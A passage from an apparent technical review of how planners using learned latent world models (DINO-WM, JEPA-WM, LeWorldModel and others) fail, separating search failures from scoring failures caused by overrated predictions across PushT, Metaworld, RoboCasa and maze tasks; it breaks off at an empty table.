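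The researchers then executed all the recorded candidates from two versions of the planner, for a total of 115,200 replays. With the standard version, none of the 900 candidates succeeded in 17 of the 20 tasks, and at least one succeeded in each of the other three. Even perfect selection among the recorded candidates would therefore have rescued only three tasks. They also trained 20 alternative scoring rules on the outcomes, and none led to better choices than the model's own cost.

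The pattern held on 96 episodes from trajectories that neither DINO-WM nor JEPA-WM, a similar model, had seen in training. Search failures made up 29 of 34 failures with DINO-WM and 23 of 28 with JEPA-WM. They also made up 19 of 25 failures in Wall, a task where an agent must pass through a door to reach its goal. In that task, a scripted path served as the known solution.

Jia and colleagues found the opposite on Metaworld, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. They used seven tasks, such as opening a door and sliding a plate, with 16 episodes each. They again took 30-step stretches of demonstrations, because Metaworld's standard protocol sets goals 100 steps away, too far for this planner to reach. An episode counted as a success if the object and the robot's hand both ended within 5 cm of their goals. The planner solved 45 of the 112 episodes with DINO-WM and 27 with JEPA-WM. All the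 failures, 67 with DINO-WM and 85 with JEPA-WM, were scoring failures.

The test compares the candidates with only one known solution, so it does not show that the model ranks all other plans correctly. A larger search might not fix a search failure, and a scoring failure can occur even if the search never tried a working plan. But the labels hardly depend on which known solution is used. When the researchers substituted other successful plans, all 20 PushT failures kept their labels, as did 49 of the 50 Metaworld failures they could check.

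### Predicted and realised costs on Metaworld

A scoring failure could come from a wrong prediction or from a poorly chosen distance. To find out which, Jia and colleagues computed the realised cost of several plans for each of the 112 Metaworld tasks with DINO-WM. The candidate with the lowest predicted cost failed 68 tasks, one more than the mean of the elites. In all 68, its realised cost was higher than predicted, by a median factor of 2.3.

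They also executed plans copied from other demonstrations, which makes a useful comparison.

| Plan | Median predicted cost | Median realised cost | Tasks where realised cost was higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest candidate from the search | 0.32 | 0.63 | 94 of 112 |
| Copied plan with the lowest predicted cost among 100 | 0.41 | 0.30 | 38 of 112 |
| Copied plan with the most similar start and end positions | 0.63 | 0.45 | 16 of 112 |
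| Known solution | 0.58 | 0.00 | 0 of 112 |

The model usually overestimated the cost of a copied plan when it was not used to choose that plan, so it was not optimistic in general. The number of underestimates rose from 16 to 38 when the model was used to choose among 100 copied plans, and to 94 when the search could propose any actions. The optimizer's curse would produce this pattern. But the free search also leaves the region covered by the demonstrations, and the model's errors are probably larger outside it, so the table cannot separate the two effects.

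Of the 94 plans that did worse than predicted, 26 still succeeded, and these made up more than half of the 44 successes. Doing worse than predicted is therefore a poor sign of failure by itself.

The distance, however, separated successful plans from failed ones well when it was computed on real outcomes. Jia and colleagues measured this with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen successful plan has a lower cost than a randomly chosen failed one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The AUROC was 0.94 for realised costs and 0.54 for predicted costs. In pairs of plans for the same task where only one succeeded, the successful plan had the lower realised cost in 98% of cases and the lower predicted cost in 25%.

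That 25% overstates how bad the model is, because many of the pairs include the search's own choice. That plan was selected for its low predicted distance to the goal, so whenever it fails and another plan succeeds, the predictions are likely to rank the two in the wrong order. For a fairer check, Jia and colleagues used the model to choose among 30 copied plans, which the search had not produced, on 168 new tasks. The chosen plan succeeded in 50% of tasks with DINO-WM and 52% with JEPA-WM, against 45% for a plan picked at random. Choosing by the same distance, but measured from the real outcomes, succeeded in 80%. The predictions therefore helped a little in choosing a plan that would work, but far less than accurate predictions would have.

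One attempt to open a door illustrates such an error. Jia and colleagues used a decoder, a network trained to turn latent states into images, to view the predicted outcome. The predicted image showed the door swung open with the hand at its edge. In the simulator, the door opened much less far and the hand ended up in front of the box. The predicted cost was 0.79 and the realised cost was 1.67, so the optimism was 0.88. The planner chose this plan over the known solution, which does open the door, because the known solution had a higher predicted cost of 1.00.

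These failures fit the definition of model exploitation well, because each chosen plan did worse than predicted and an accurate model would have ranked the known solution ahead of it. It is less clear how many of the 68 tasks the planner would have solved with accurate predictions, because the search might still have missed every working plan. The failures are also far from independent, since four of the seven kinds of task (reaching, opening a door, closing a drawer and sliding a plate) account for 56 of the 68, while pressing a button accounts for one.

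### A real-robot model and a degraded one

Jia and colleagues repeated the test in RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen, with two models trained on recordings of real robots: a version of DINO-WM and the billion-parameter V-JEPA-2-AC. The 90 tasks came from 14 demonstrations of picking up a bottle. The planner failed 15 tasks with DINO-WM and 10 with V-JEPA-2-AC, and all 25 failures were scoring failures.

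Some of these differences were small. With V-JEPA-2-AC, the known solution's cost was only 3% to 19% higher than that of the lowest-cost candidate. The tasks were also easy. Holding the arm still was enough to solve 69 of the 90, and only nine required moving the object more than a centimetre. They mostly test whether the hand reaches the right place.

On separate development tasks, the distance again ranked real outcomes much better than predicted ones. For DINO-WM, the AUROC was 0.89 on real outcomes and 0.55 on predicted ones. For V-JEPA-2-AC, it was 0.97 and 0.38, although these figures come from eight tasks. Both models also predicted too little movement. The predicted change, compared with standing still, was typically 40% of the real change for DINO-WM and 31% for V-JEPA-2-AC. Errors grew as the actions became less like any demonstration.

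So far the type of failure had varied with the environment, so Metaworld might be a different kind of problem from PushT. To rule this out, the researchers kept the PushT tasks, the encoder and the planner fixed and degraded only the predictor, by rounding its numbers more and more coarsely. The table gives the number of scoring failures on 32 development tasks.

| Precision of the predictor | DINO-WM | JEPA-WM |
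|---|---|---|
| Full | 2 of 32 | 2 of 32 |
| 6 bits | 12 of 32 | 0 of 32 |
| 5 bits | 19 of 32 | 3 of 32 |
| 4 bits | 29 of 32 | 8 of 32 |
| 3 bits | 32 of 32 | 32 of 32 |

This is the study's best evidence that prediction errors cause scoring failures, because nothing else changed. Rounding to 5 bits ruined DINO-WM's choices in more than half of the tasks but hardly affected JEPA-WM's.

Longer rollouts had a similar effect on DINO-WM but not on JEPA-WM. When goals were 60 steps away instead of 30, and the planning horizon was extended to match, scoring failures rose to 13 of 25 with DINO-WM but made up only 1 of 19 with JEPA-WM.

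All these tests ran one complete plan without replanning, so they measure how good a single decision was, not whether replanning would have corrected a bad one.

### Costs that jump after execution

Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond One-Step Accuracy*, looked for overrated plans in a planner that does replan, though only after executing all 25 steps of a plan. Their task was OGBench-Cube, in which a simulated arm must move a cube to a target. They compared LeWorldModel, a compact model that learns its encoder and predictor together from images, with their own model, SALT. SALT predicts the next latent state as

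$$\hat z_{t+1} = A(a_t)\, \hat z_t + b(a_t),$$

where the matrix $A$ and the vector $b$ depend on the action but not on the state. An error $\delta$ in the current state becomes $A(a_t)\,\delta$ in the next one, so a given sequence of actions stretches or shrinks an error in the same way wherever it starts. Zhang and colleagues also trained SALT on five-step rollouts, whereas LeWorldModel learned to predict one step.

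Zhang and colleagues compared predicted costs from two successive searches. The first, $\hat c$, is the average predicted cost of the elites in the last round of the first search. The robot then executes the resulting plan, takes a new image and starts a second search. The average predicted cost of the elites in the first round of that search is $c$. If the first plan brought the cube close to its target, low-cost plans should now be easy to find, so $c$ should be low. They called a failed episode a mismatch if $c/\hat c$ was greater than 5. They chose this threshold from a gap in the ratios of LeWorldModel's failures on one of three sets of episodes, then kept it fixed.

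LeWorldModel failed 52 of 150 episodes, and 35 of these failures (23.3% of all episodes) were mismatches. SALT failed nine of the same episodes, and three of these failures (2.0% of all episodes) were mismatches. SALT solved every episode that LeWorldModel solved, plus 43 more.

The ratio does not measure optimism, because $c$ is itself a prediction of where a further 25 steps would lead. It could overcount, since the elites of a first round are usually worse than those of a last round, even with a perfect model. It could also undercount. If the model wrongly predicts that the cube will stick to the arm, and repeats the mistake after the first attempt fails, $c$ will be low again and the test will miss the exploitation. Zhang and colleagues computed the ratio only for failed episodes, so it is unclear how often costs jump in successful ones. The 23.3% is a rough indicator of how often overrated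 plans led to failure, and the large drop with SALT is more informative than either figure alone.

### One decision in detail

*PhyLatent* (Zeng, Ren and colleagues, 2026) replayed individual decisions from failed episodes in the same cube task, again with LeWorldModel. In one replay, they restored the simulator to the start of the episode and executed both the original plan and an alternative that the search had scored in an early round.

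| Plan | Predicted cost | Realised cost | Optimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original plan | 2.87 | 227.16 | 224.29 |
| Alternative | 55.00 | 81.32 | 26.32 |

The alternative brought the cube to its target at step 22, while the original episode had not succeeded after 50 steps. The distance ranked the two real outcomes correctly, since it was about 146 lower for the alternative. The model underestimated this distance for both plans, but its error was so much larger for the original plan that the order reversed. This is a clear case of exploitation, because the search had found a working plan and dropped it for one that the model overrated.

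Still, a CEM planner executes the mean of its elites, so correcting these two scores might not have made it execute the alternative. Zeng and colleagues also picked their cases to illustrate particular faults, so the cases do not give a rate.

In another of their replays, the mistake had a different cause. A plan that left the cube 10 cm from its target had a realised cost of 207, while one that brought it within 1.5 cm had a cost of 345. The encoder placed the worse outcome nearer to the goal, so an exact prediction would have led to the same mistake. This may be a common problem for LeWorldModel on this task. Zeng and colleagues compared real images in pairs, one physically close to a reference image and one far from it. In 45.5% of comparisons, the far image's latent state was at least as near to the reference's as the close image's was, where chance would give 50%. They rescaled the latent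 states to equal length before comparing them, so the figure does not apply exactly to the planner's cost.

### Failures that remain when predictions are exact

If model exploitation caused most failures, a planner with exact predictions should rarely fail. Gao, Han and colleagues (2026) tested this in *IMWM* by replacing LeWorldModel's predictor with the simulator. They ran the simulator on every candidate plan and encoded the resulting image, leaving the encoder, the distance and the search size unchanged. They ran 600 episodes per task.

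On OGBench-Cube, exact predictions raised success from 66.2% to 76.8%, removing about a third of the failures. In the two-room task, success fell slightly, from 87.7% to 85.5%. The planner still failed 139 episodes in the cube task and 87 in the two-room task when it had no prediction error to exploit.

Gao and colleagues attribute these failures to the search. In 127 of the 139 and 86 of the 87, the populations they recorded at two planning steps contained no candidate that reached the goal. When a population did contain such candidates, one of them almost always had the lowest cost. The failures are search failures by the definition used here, because with exact predictions a plan that ends at the goal would have had a cost near zero and been chosen.

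The distance used to guide the search may explain the failures, even if the search was large enough. When a population contained any goal-reaching candidates, they made up about 93% to 95% of it, which suggests that the populations came from late in the search, after it had converged. Because the distance guides that convergence, it can lead the search away from the goal, even if it would have ranked a goal-reaching candidate correctly once one was found.

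*Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* supports this reading for the two-room task. In runs on 100 start-goal pairs, giving its planner exact predictions lowered success from 92% to 84% for goals 25 steps away, from 65% to 58% at 50 steps and from 24% to 19% at 75 steps. With the same exact predictions and the same search, measuring distance along a chain of neighbouring training states instead of in a straight line raised success to 100% in all three cases. The predictions and the size of the search were therefore good enough, and the straight-line distance was the problem.

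Results on the other tasks were more mixed. With the straight-line distance, exact predictions raised success on the cube task by 7 to 12 percentage points. On PushT they raised it by 4 points at an offset of 25 steps and by 15 points at 50, and made almost no difference at 100. Prediction errors clearly caused some of the failures, but even with exact predictions the planner failed on 44% of cube pairs at the shortest offset.

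The same paper tested whether CEM exploits the model by choosing plans whose predicted end state is close to the goal but far from all training data. It kept the straight-line distance and added a penalty for distance from the training data. This helped in only 4 of 12 settings, by 1 to 14 percentage points, and did slight harm in several others, so such plans were not the main cause of failure. However, the penalty could not catch every kind of exploitation. In the door example, the predicted end state looked like an ordinary image of an open door, so a penalty on unfamiliar end states would probably not have stopped the planner from choosing that plan.

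### Why prediction error on recordings is a poor warning

In the small experiment described in the previous section, prediction error on held-back recordings was almost uncorrelated with planning success.

When Zhang and colleagues compared SALT with LeWorldModel, SALT had the larger one-step prediction error but the higher success rate in each of four environments. Its error was 1.48 to 2.19 times LeWorldModel's, and its success rate averaged 92.7% against 82.7%.

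Measuring error over a whole rollout helps only partly. On PushT, SALT's rollout error was larger than the other model's for the first four steps and smaller after that. In the cube task, the two models had similar rollout errors over most of the horizon, yet their success rates differed by 26.7 percentage points. These rollouts followed recorded actions, while the planner's failures depend on the actions its search selects.

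Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models*, directly measured how well the model ranks plans. For each of 30 start-goal pairs on PushT, they drew 64 random action sequences, scored them with the model and executed them in the simulator. They computed the rank correlation between the predicted latent cost and the physical distance to the goal. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

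They compared LeWorldModel with two variants. The first also learned to recover the action from two successive latent states. The second learned to do this and to predict the demonstrated action from the current state and the goal.

| Model | Rank correlation | Planning success |
|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 0.28 | 49.3% |
| With action recovery | 0.42 | 64.0% |
| With action recovery and goal-directed actions | 0.41 | 92.7% |

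Wang and colleagues also trained simple linear readouts to recover quantities such as the physical state from the latent states. The readouts' accuracy differed by at most 0.03 between the models, on a scale where 1 is perfect. A latent space can therefore contain the right information and still lead to poor rankings of plans. This comparison measures what the latent states contain rather than prediction error, but it is also evidence against judging a planner by tests that involve no planning.

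Rank correlation on random plans is also an unreliable warning. The two variants had almost the same correlation, yet one succeeded far more often than the other. LeWorldModel had a correlation of only 0.55 in the two-room task but succeeded in 98% of episodes. A search can succeed even when parts of the ranking are wrong, and the plans it converges on are unlike random ones. A more direct test is to execute the plans the planner selects, as Jia and colleagues did on Metaworld.

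### The rates side by side

The table collects the main counts. "Scoring" means that the known solution did not beat every candidate in the known-solution test.

| Source | Task and model | What the count covers | Share of failures | Share of all tasks or episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | PushT development tasks, DINO-WM | Scoring | 3 of 20 | 3 of 64 (5%) |
| Jia and colleagues | PushT unseen episodes, DINO-WM | Scoring | 5 of 34 | 5 of 96 (5%) |
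| Jia and colleagues | PushT unseen episodes, JEPA-WM | Scoring | 5 of 28 | 5 of 96 (5%) |
| Jia and colleagues | Wall, DINO-WM | Scoring | 6 of 25 | 6 of 64 (9%) |
| Jia and colleagues | Metaworld, DINO-WM | Scoring | 67 of 67 | 67 of 112 (60%) |
| Jia and colleagues | Metaworld, JEPA-WM | Scoring | 85 of 85 | 85 of 112 (76%) |
| Jia and colleagues | RoboCasa, DINO-WM | Scoring | 15 of 15 | 15 of 90 (17%) |
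| Jia and colleagues | RoboCasa, V-JEPA-2-AC | Scoring | 10 of 10 | 10 of 90 (11%) |
| Jia and colleagues | Metaworld, DINO-WM, cheapest candidate | Realised cost above predicted | 68 of 68 | 94 of 112 (84%), successes included |
| Zhang and colleagues | OGBench-Cube, LeWorldModel | Failure with a cost ratio above 5 | 35 of 52 | 35 of 150 (23%) |
| Zhang and colleagues | OGBench-Cube, SALT | Failure with a cost ratio above 5 | 3 of 9 | 3 of 150 (2%) |
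| Gao and colleagues | OGBench-Cube, exact predictions | No goal-reaching candidate | 127 of 139 | 127 of 600 (21%) |
| Gao and colleagues | Two rooms, exact predictions | No goal-reaching candidate | 86 of 87 | 86 of 600 (14%) |

Scoring failures range from 5% to 76% of tasks, so no single figure describes how often planners exploit their models. The rate depends on the task, the model, how strict the success test is and the protocol. LeWorldModel's success rate on PushT is 49% in Wang and colleagues' experiments and 87% in Zhang and colleagues', so small differences between rows from different papers mean little. The contrast between PushT and Metaworld is more trustworthy, because the same researchers used the same test on both and found the contrast with two models.

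### What the machines did

A plan can be mis-scored without being erratic or unsafe, so these rates don't measure how often actions are erratic or unsafe. The success tests check final positions, not abrupt commands, collisions or excessive force.

Many of the Metaworld failures were mild. With DINO-WM, the planner put the object within 5 cm of its goal in 80 of 112 tasks, but the hand was also in place in only 45 of those. So in 35 of the 67 failures, only the hand was out of place.

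The few descriptions of the motions mostly concern machines that stop short or get stuck. In the Wall task, Jia and colleagues report that the agent often stayed on the side where it started. *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* reports that in every failed episode of the two-room task, the agent became trapped in one region until the episode ended. With the improved distance and the learned predictor, a few runs still got stuck against the wall beside the doorway. A physical robot pushing against a wall could exceed a force limit, but the paper treats the agent as a point and does not measure force.

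The closest thing to a needless movement comes from RoboCasa. On 49 development tasks, keeping the arm still succeeded in 31, while the planner with DINO-WM succeeded in 18. Many of these tasks required the hand to move only 3 to 5 cm, which is within the margin for success. Jia and colleagues note that the planner often moved the arm away from the goal, but they do not say whether the movement was abrupt.

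## Experiments that make the planner search harder

The replays above mostly left each planner's search unchanged. Other experiments give the planner more samples or more gradient steps and then execute the resulting plans. If the realised cost falls along with the predicted cost, the extra search has found better plans, but if only the predicted cost falls, it has found plans whose cost the model underestimates. In the tests so far, extra search usually helps up to a point. After that, it mostly just lowers the predicted cost, although it seldom makes the executed plans clearly worse.

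### Gradient steps in a maze

In *CriticJEPA*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) tracked a gradient planner in AntMaze, a simulated maze that a four-legged robot must cross. Their world model, H-JEPA, has three levels. The upper levels choose latent states as subgoals, and the bottom level plans the robot's movements towards the current one. The planner starts from random plans and improves them with up to 90 gradient steps.

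The researchers saved the simulator's state at 720 moments when the robot was about to replan. From each state, they executed the plan as it stood after 0, 10, 30 and 90 gradient steps, for the 5 or 10 time steps that the robot carries out before it replans. The realised cost, here the squared latent distance to the subgoal, fell from 25.3 to 23.0 in the first 10 gradient steps. It then stalled, at 22.8 after 30 steps and 23.4 after 90, while the predicted cost kept falling. Over the whole search, the predicted cost fell by about 10 and the realised cost by about 2, so optimism rose from 8.6 to 16.7.

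The planner minimises a cost over its full horizon, but these figures are for the end of the part the robot executes. Later gradient steps may have improved a part of the plan that the robot never executed. That could explain why the realised cost stalled, but not why the model's error grew on the part the robot did execute.

Liu and colleagues explain the pattern by splitting the gradient in two. If $\epsilon(a)$ is the optimism of plan $a$, its predicted cost is $C_{\text{pred}}(a) = C_{\text{real}}(a) - \epsilon(a)$, so the direction in which a gradient step moves the plan is

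$$-\nabla_a C_{\text{pred}}(a) = -\nabla_a C_{\text{real}}(a) + \nabla_a \epsilon(a).$$

The first term lowers the realised cost and the second raises the optimism. Early in a search, the realised cost may slope steeply, in which case the first term dominates. Near the best plan within reach, that slope flattens, leaving mostly the slope of the error. This would produce early gains followed by a stall, but the formula is an identity, so we can't use it to determine how large either term was in AntMaze.

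The formula also shows how a model can be accurate enough to compare plans and still give a misleading gradient. Suppose optimism varies with one number in the plan as $0.01\sin(1000a)$. It never exceeds 0.01, which is too little to affect most comparisons, but its slope reaches 10. If the realised cost has a slope of 1, the gradient mostly follows the error. An error like this could trap the search but could not add much optimism. A rise of 8 in optimism requires errors that keep growing as the plan changes. Such growth is likely if, as *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) argues, gradient descent takes the model outside its training data.

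### Ranking recorded plans and search results

Liu and colleagues then tested whether the same model could still compare plans. At each of 300 saved states, they executed eight action sequences recorded from similar starting states and eight plans that had each scored best in a separate gradient search. A random pick from eight would be the best one 12.5% of the time.

| Plans | Rank correlation of predicted and realised cost | Model picks the best of eight | Realised cost of its pick | Mean optimism |
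|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded actions | 0.41 | 27.0% | 30.1 | 1.9 |
| Results of gradient search | −0.03 | 12.0% | 24.3 | 17.4 |

The model ranked the recorded actions usefully but ranked its own search results no better than chance. Some of this drop would occur even if the errors had stayed the same, because the eight search winners probably have similar predicted costs, so small errors can change their order. But the errors also grew, with mean optimism nine times as high for the search results.

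The search results nevertheless had a lower realised cost than the recorded actions. Liu and colleagues had matched the recorded actions to the robot's starting state but not to its goal, so many of them did not lead to the goal. Gradient search made real progress towards the goal, but the model's predictions could then no longer identify the best of the search results.

Increasing the number of starting plans at the bottom level from 100 to 500 did not help. The average success rate over three runs was 72% with 100 plans and 70% with 500. The three runs with 100 plans solved 68%, 80% and 68% of the same 50 tasks, but at least one of them solved 92% of the tasks. Working plans were therefore available for nearly every task, but whether a run found them depended on its random start. In failed attempts, 2.3% of subgoals appeared to lie inside walls, against 0.9% in successful ones, based on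 a simple readout that turns latent states into maze positions. A planner with several levels can therefore choose unreachable subgoals even when the final goal is reachable.

Liu and colleagues started from the proposals of a trained generator and penalised departures from them. Two gradient steps raised success from 84.0% to 94.7%, but ten steps gave 91.3% and twenty gave 90.7%. The first two steps gained 16 episodes out of 150. The drop from two steps to twenty is only six episodes, which could be chance.

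### Four times as many samples

Jia and colleagues ran the most careful test of a larger CEM search. They raised the number of samples per round from 300 to 1,200, kept everything else the same, and executed the plans from both searches. Before computing the larger search's realised costs, they predicted that realised cost would change along with predicted cost on PushT, where most failures were search failures, but not on Metaworld, where all failures were scoring failures. In the table, costs are for the lowest-cost candidate and successes are for the mean of the elites.

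| Change from 300 to 1,200 samples | PushT, DINO-WM | PushT, JEPA-WM | Metaworld, DINO-WM | Metaworld, JEPA-WM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median predicted cost | 0.067 to 0.059 | 0.081 to 0.072 | 0.317 to 0.308 | 0.345 to 0.335 |
| Median realised cost | 0.170 to 0.126 | 0.112 to 0.109 | 0.628 to 0.667 | 0.664, unchanged |
| Rank correlation of the two changes | 0.51 | 0.24 | −0.10 | −0.02 |
| Successes | 62 to 70 of 96 | 68 to 70 of 96 | 45 to 43 of 112 | 27 to 34 of 112 |

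With DINO-WM, the results match the prediction. On Metaworld, the larger search lowered the predicted cost in 108 of 112 tasks but the realised cost in only 48. It solved 11 tasks that the smaller search failed and failed 13 that the smaller search solved, so it changed which tasks were solved more than how many. In one example, the larger search found a plate-sliding plan with a lower predicted cost, but the plate stopped short of its goal. On PushT, the gain from 62 to 70 solved episodes is larger than the usual variation between runs, since the ordinary search solved 61 to 63 with three random seeds.

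The JEPA-WM results are less clear. The correlations differ between the two environments in the predicted direction, but the 95% interval for the difference includes zero (−0.10 to 0.61). The 70 successes on PushT are weak evidence because the ordinary search solved between 61 and 68, depending on the seed. On Metaworld, the predicted cost again fell in 108 tasks, yet successes rose by seven, more than the three that Jia and colleagues had allowed for. That rise could also be due to chance (p = 0.21), and in nine of the 15 newly solved tasks the hand or the object ended within half a centimetre of the 5 cm limit.

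A larger search does not always fix a search failure on PushT. Across both models, it fixed 16 of 52 search failures and 3 of 10 scoring failures, about the same share of each, but failed in 9 of the 130 cases that had succeeded before.

To test whether a smaller search would reduce exploitation, Jia and colleagues cut the samples per round from 300 to 60 and then to 30 on 28 Metaworld development tasks. At both smaller sizes, successes fell from 13 to 9 with DINO-WM and from 11 to 8 with JEPA-WM. Every remaining failure was a scoring failure, even with only 450 candidates in total.

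A larger CEM run also samples different plans, so a separate test varied only the number of candidates. It reused the 168 Metaworld tasks in which the model had chosen among 30 copied plans, but had the model choose from random subsets of them. With DINO-WM, the chosen plan succeeded in 54% of tasks with five candidates, slightly more than with all 30. Choosing by realised cost succeeded in 68% with five and kept improving as candidates were added. The model therefore failed to pick out the extra working plans, as expected from the optimizer's curse, but the small fall in its success rate is weak evidence that having more candidates does harm.

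### When a larger search pays off

Cutting the search too far lowers the success rate. On PushT, Zhang and Li found that a single plan succeeded in 12.5% of episodes with a small search and in 67.4% with DINO-WM's released settings. With the same total number of samples, one wide search solved 70 of 144 episodes, while several narrow searches with replanning in between solved 52.

The benefit of more search levels off. In *Control-Geometry Straightening for Sampling-Based Latent Planning* (2026), CEM with LeWorldModel solved 0% of PushT episodes with a sample budget of 1, 56% with 8, 83% with 32, 89% with 128 and 87% with 256. The difference between the last two is well within the variation between seeds. *How Much Planning Is Enough?* (2026) reports that a planner with another model, INTACT, solved 96% of PushT episodes with either 2,400 or 9,000 candidates. The amount of search needed varies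 widely. The paper's method for choosing a budget selected 3.3% of the full search for INTACT on the cube task and 80% for LeWorldModel on Reacher, another control task.

Extra search also helps little when the score doesn't distinguish better plans from worse ones. *Aim Short to Reach Far* varied CEM from 1 to 30 rounds on PushT. With the distant final goal as its target, the planner solved 1.6% of tasks after one round and 2.3% after 30. With nearer targets taken from observed states, the same increase in rounds raised success from 3.1% to 69.5%. More search therefore helps when the model would give a working plan a good score but the planner hasn't found one yet. It is unlikely to fix a plan that scores badly because the goal is too far away.

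Direct evidence that more planning hurts is scarcer. *When More Planning Hurts* (2026) describes one scene in which a planner solved the task after 4 updates with a plan that had a predicted cost of 19.7. After 8 or 12 updates, it chose a plan with a predicted cost of 10.3 and failed. With a second version of the model in the same scene, 12 updates lowered the predicted cost from 21.7 to 7.5, and the planner again failed. The paper lists several possible causes, including model error, a poor distance measure and later decisions by the planner. The example shows that a plan with a lower predicted cost can fail, but a single scene can't establish how often this happens.

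### Searching over learned macro-actions

A planner has more room to exploit model errors when it chooses among learned codes instead of ordinary actions. In *Mind the Gap*, Caselli, Massafra and colleagues (2026) added a second level to LeWorldModel. An encoder compresses a stretch of ordinary actions into a macro-action, a vector of 32 numbers, and a high-level predictor estimates the latent state each macro-action leads to. CEM searches for a sequence of macro-actions whose predicted end state is close to the goal. The state predicted after the first macro-action becomes a subgoal for the original planner.

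On PushT with goals 50 steps away, adding a second planning level lowered the success rate from 52.7% to 38.7%. Replacing the chosen subgoals with real future states from recordings raised the two-level planner's success rate to 73.3%, so the lower level could follow good subgoals. Images decoded from the chosen subgoals were blurred and did not match positions the block could reach. These subgoals resemble the unreachable goals described earlier that no real observation produces.

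To find out why, the researchers compared three kinds of two-stage forecast. The first is teacher-forced, meaning the model starts each stage from the true latent state. The second is open-loop, meaning the model starts the second stage from its own first prediction. Both use macro-actions encoded from a recording. The third is also open-loop but uses macro-actions that CEM selected.

| Forecast | Squared error, stage 1 | Squared error, stage 2 |
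|---|---|---|
| Teacher-forced, recorded macro-actions | 0.081 | 0.104 |
| Open-loop, recorded macro-actions | 0.081 | 0.216 |
| Open-loop, macro-actions chosen by CEM | 0.347 | 0.011 |

Errors normally grow from one stage to the next, but the final-stage error in the last row is small because CEM was minimising the distance at that stage, so it is not evidence that the forecast was accurate. The recorded macro-actions do lead along the recorded path, yet the model placed their end about 20 times as far from its target, in squared distance, as the end of CEM's plan. This is the pattern of a scoring failure. The large first-stage error is less conclusive. Caselli and colleagues made these forecasts without executing the chosen plans, so CEM could in principle have found a different valid route, though the blurred subgoals and the poor success rate make that unlikely.

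Macro-actions are easy to exploit because the encoder produces only a small part of the space that CEM searches. The robot can perform any ordinary action within its limits, but an arbitrary vector of 32 numbers may not correspond to any sequence of actions, and the predictor still returns a state for it.

Caselli and colleagues therefore kept the search close to macro-actions encoded from the training data, by sampling small changes to recorded sequences. For goals 50 steps away, the best success rate with regular replanning rose from 38.7% to 48.7%. For goals 75 steps away, it rose from 15.3% to 32.7%, compared with 18.0% for the original planner. When the planner instead chose its subgoals once and followed them in order, success reached 64.0% at 50 steps but only 22.0% at 75 steps, perhaps because the planner could not correct a bad list of subgoals.

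These are the best results from a sweep of settings, so they look better than typical results. Across the sweep, the restriction raised success in 16 of 23 PushT settings but lowered it in 16 of 23 settings on the cube task. Staying near the data evidently removes some good plans along with the overrated ones. Caselli and colleagues also did not vary the amount of search, so their experiment shows that CEM exploited this predictor but not whether a longer search exploited it more.

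### Scoring a step that the robot never executes

Some of the extra search goes into steps that the robot never executes. Vesessook and Yang point out in *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data* that planners using MPC often score the predicted state at the end of a horizon $H$ but execute only the first $K < H$ steps before replanning.

Suppose a robot plans five steps, executes the first, and then plans five more. A plan that waits one step before moving can score as well as one that moves at once, as long as both reach the goal by step five. The robot may therefore wait, replan, and choose to wait again. This can happen even if every prediction is correct and each plan would succeed if completed. A larger search would not help, because both plans score the same.

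Vesessook and Yang found that scoring the state at the end of the executed part of the plan restored performance on PushT and in the two-room task. Adding up costs along the way substantially restored performance on a broader set of standard tasks. Caselli and colleagues found a similar effect in their sweep. With a low-level horizon of five blocks of actions and goals 25 steps away, their two-level planner succeeded in 79.3% of episodes when it executed all five blocks before replanning and in 44.0% when it executed one. Replanning more often gives the planner fresher observations, which should have helped, so the drop suggests that the first block of a good five-block plan is often a poor choice by itself.

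Scoring only the executed part makes the planner more short-sighted, which matters when the robot must first move away from its goal. On a deceptive navigation task with a distant door, the best planner in this family reached 26.5%, while methods that steered through waypoints reached 78.8% to 92.7%.

### Sampling compared with gradients

A sampling planner doesn't compute the slope of the model's error, so small ripples in that error are less likely to mislead it. But it can still exploit the model because it selects plans by predicted cost. CEM did so on Metaworld and in the macro-action search, much as gradient descent did in AntMaze. None of these experiments compared how optimistic the two methods were on the same model, but a safety test covered later found them similarly optimistic.

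CEM usually finds working plans more often than gradient descent. On the 192 PushT episodes that Jia and colleagues ran across two models, CEM solved 130 and gradient descent solved 18. In *When More Planning Hurts*, CEM solved 7 of 16 tasks at 0.7 seconds each and the gradient method Adam solved 5 at 6.6 seconds each, but the difference in success is too small to show which is better. Sampling alone does not explain CEM's lead on PushT, because MPPI also samples and solved only 3 of the 192 episodes, though its settings were not tuned for PushT. Gradient descent can also fail without exploiting the model, by getting stuck at a plan that the model correctly rates as bad.

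These experiments did not count erratic or unsafe actions, but one PushT episode shows that a weak search can produce a bad plan without exploiting model errors. Jia and colleagues tried iCEM, a variant of CEM that samples smoother action sequences. Over 30 rounds, iCEM's lowest predicted cost fell only from 1.10 to 1.02, while ordinary CEM reached 0.11. The iCEM plan drove the pusher off the edge of the canvas, where the cost was flat and gave the search no direction back. The failure was in the search, because a demonstrated plan that solved the task had a lower predicted cost than iCEM's plan.

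## Experiments with goals the planner cannot reach

Planners fail far more often when the goal is out of reach, but in the experiments below, prediction error seems to explain only a small part of the difference. More often, the cause is how the planner encodes the goal or measures distance to it. In theory, an unreachable goal should also make the planner more likely to choose a plan whose outcome the model predicts wrongly. These experiments barely test that, because most compare success rates, which give little information about what happened in a failed run.

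A machine that can't reach its goal may stop short and stay there (stalling), keep moving without lasting progress (wandering), or repeatedly choose plans that its model wrongly predicts will bring it closer (pursuing a false prediction). The third behaviour can look like either of the first two, so identifying it requires comparing predicted and realised costs. Any of the three becomes harmful if the motion breaks a limit on force, collision or workspace.

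### Goals beyond the rollout horizon

The clearest test of distant goals comes from *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, which used 16 simulated manipulation tasks from Metaworld with 20 episodes each. An expert needs 16 to 53 control steps for these tasks, but the planner looked only five steps ahead. To control how far away the target was, the researchers reset it at every control step. They found the point in an expert demonstration that most resembled the robot's current state and set the target 5 or 20 steps after that point. They then repeated the test with the simulator in place of the world model, so that every prediction was exact.

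| Predictor | Target 5 steps ahead | Target 20 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|
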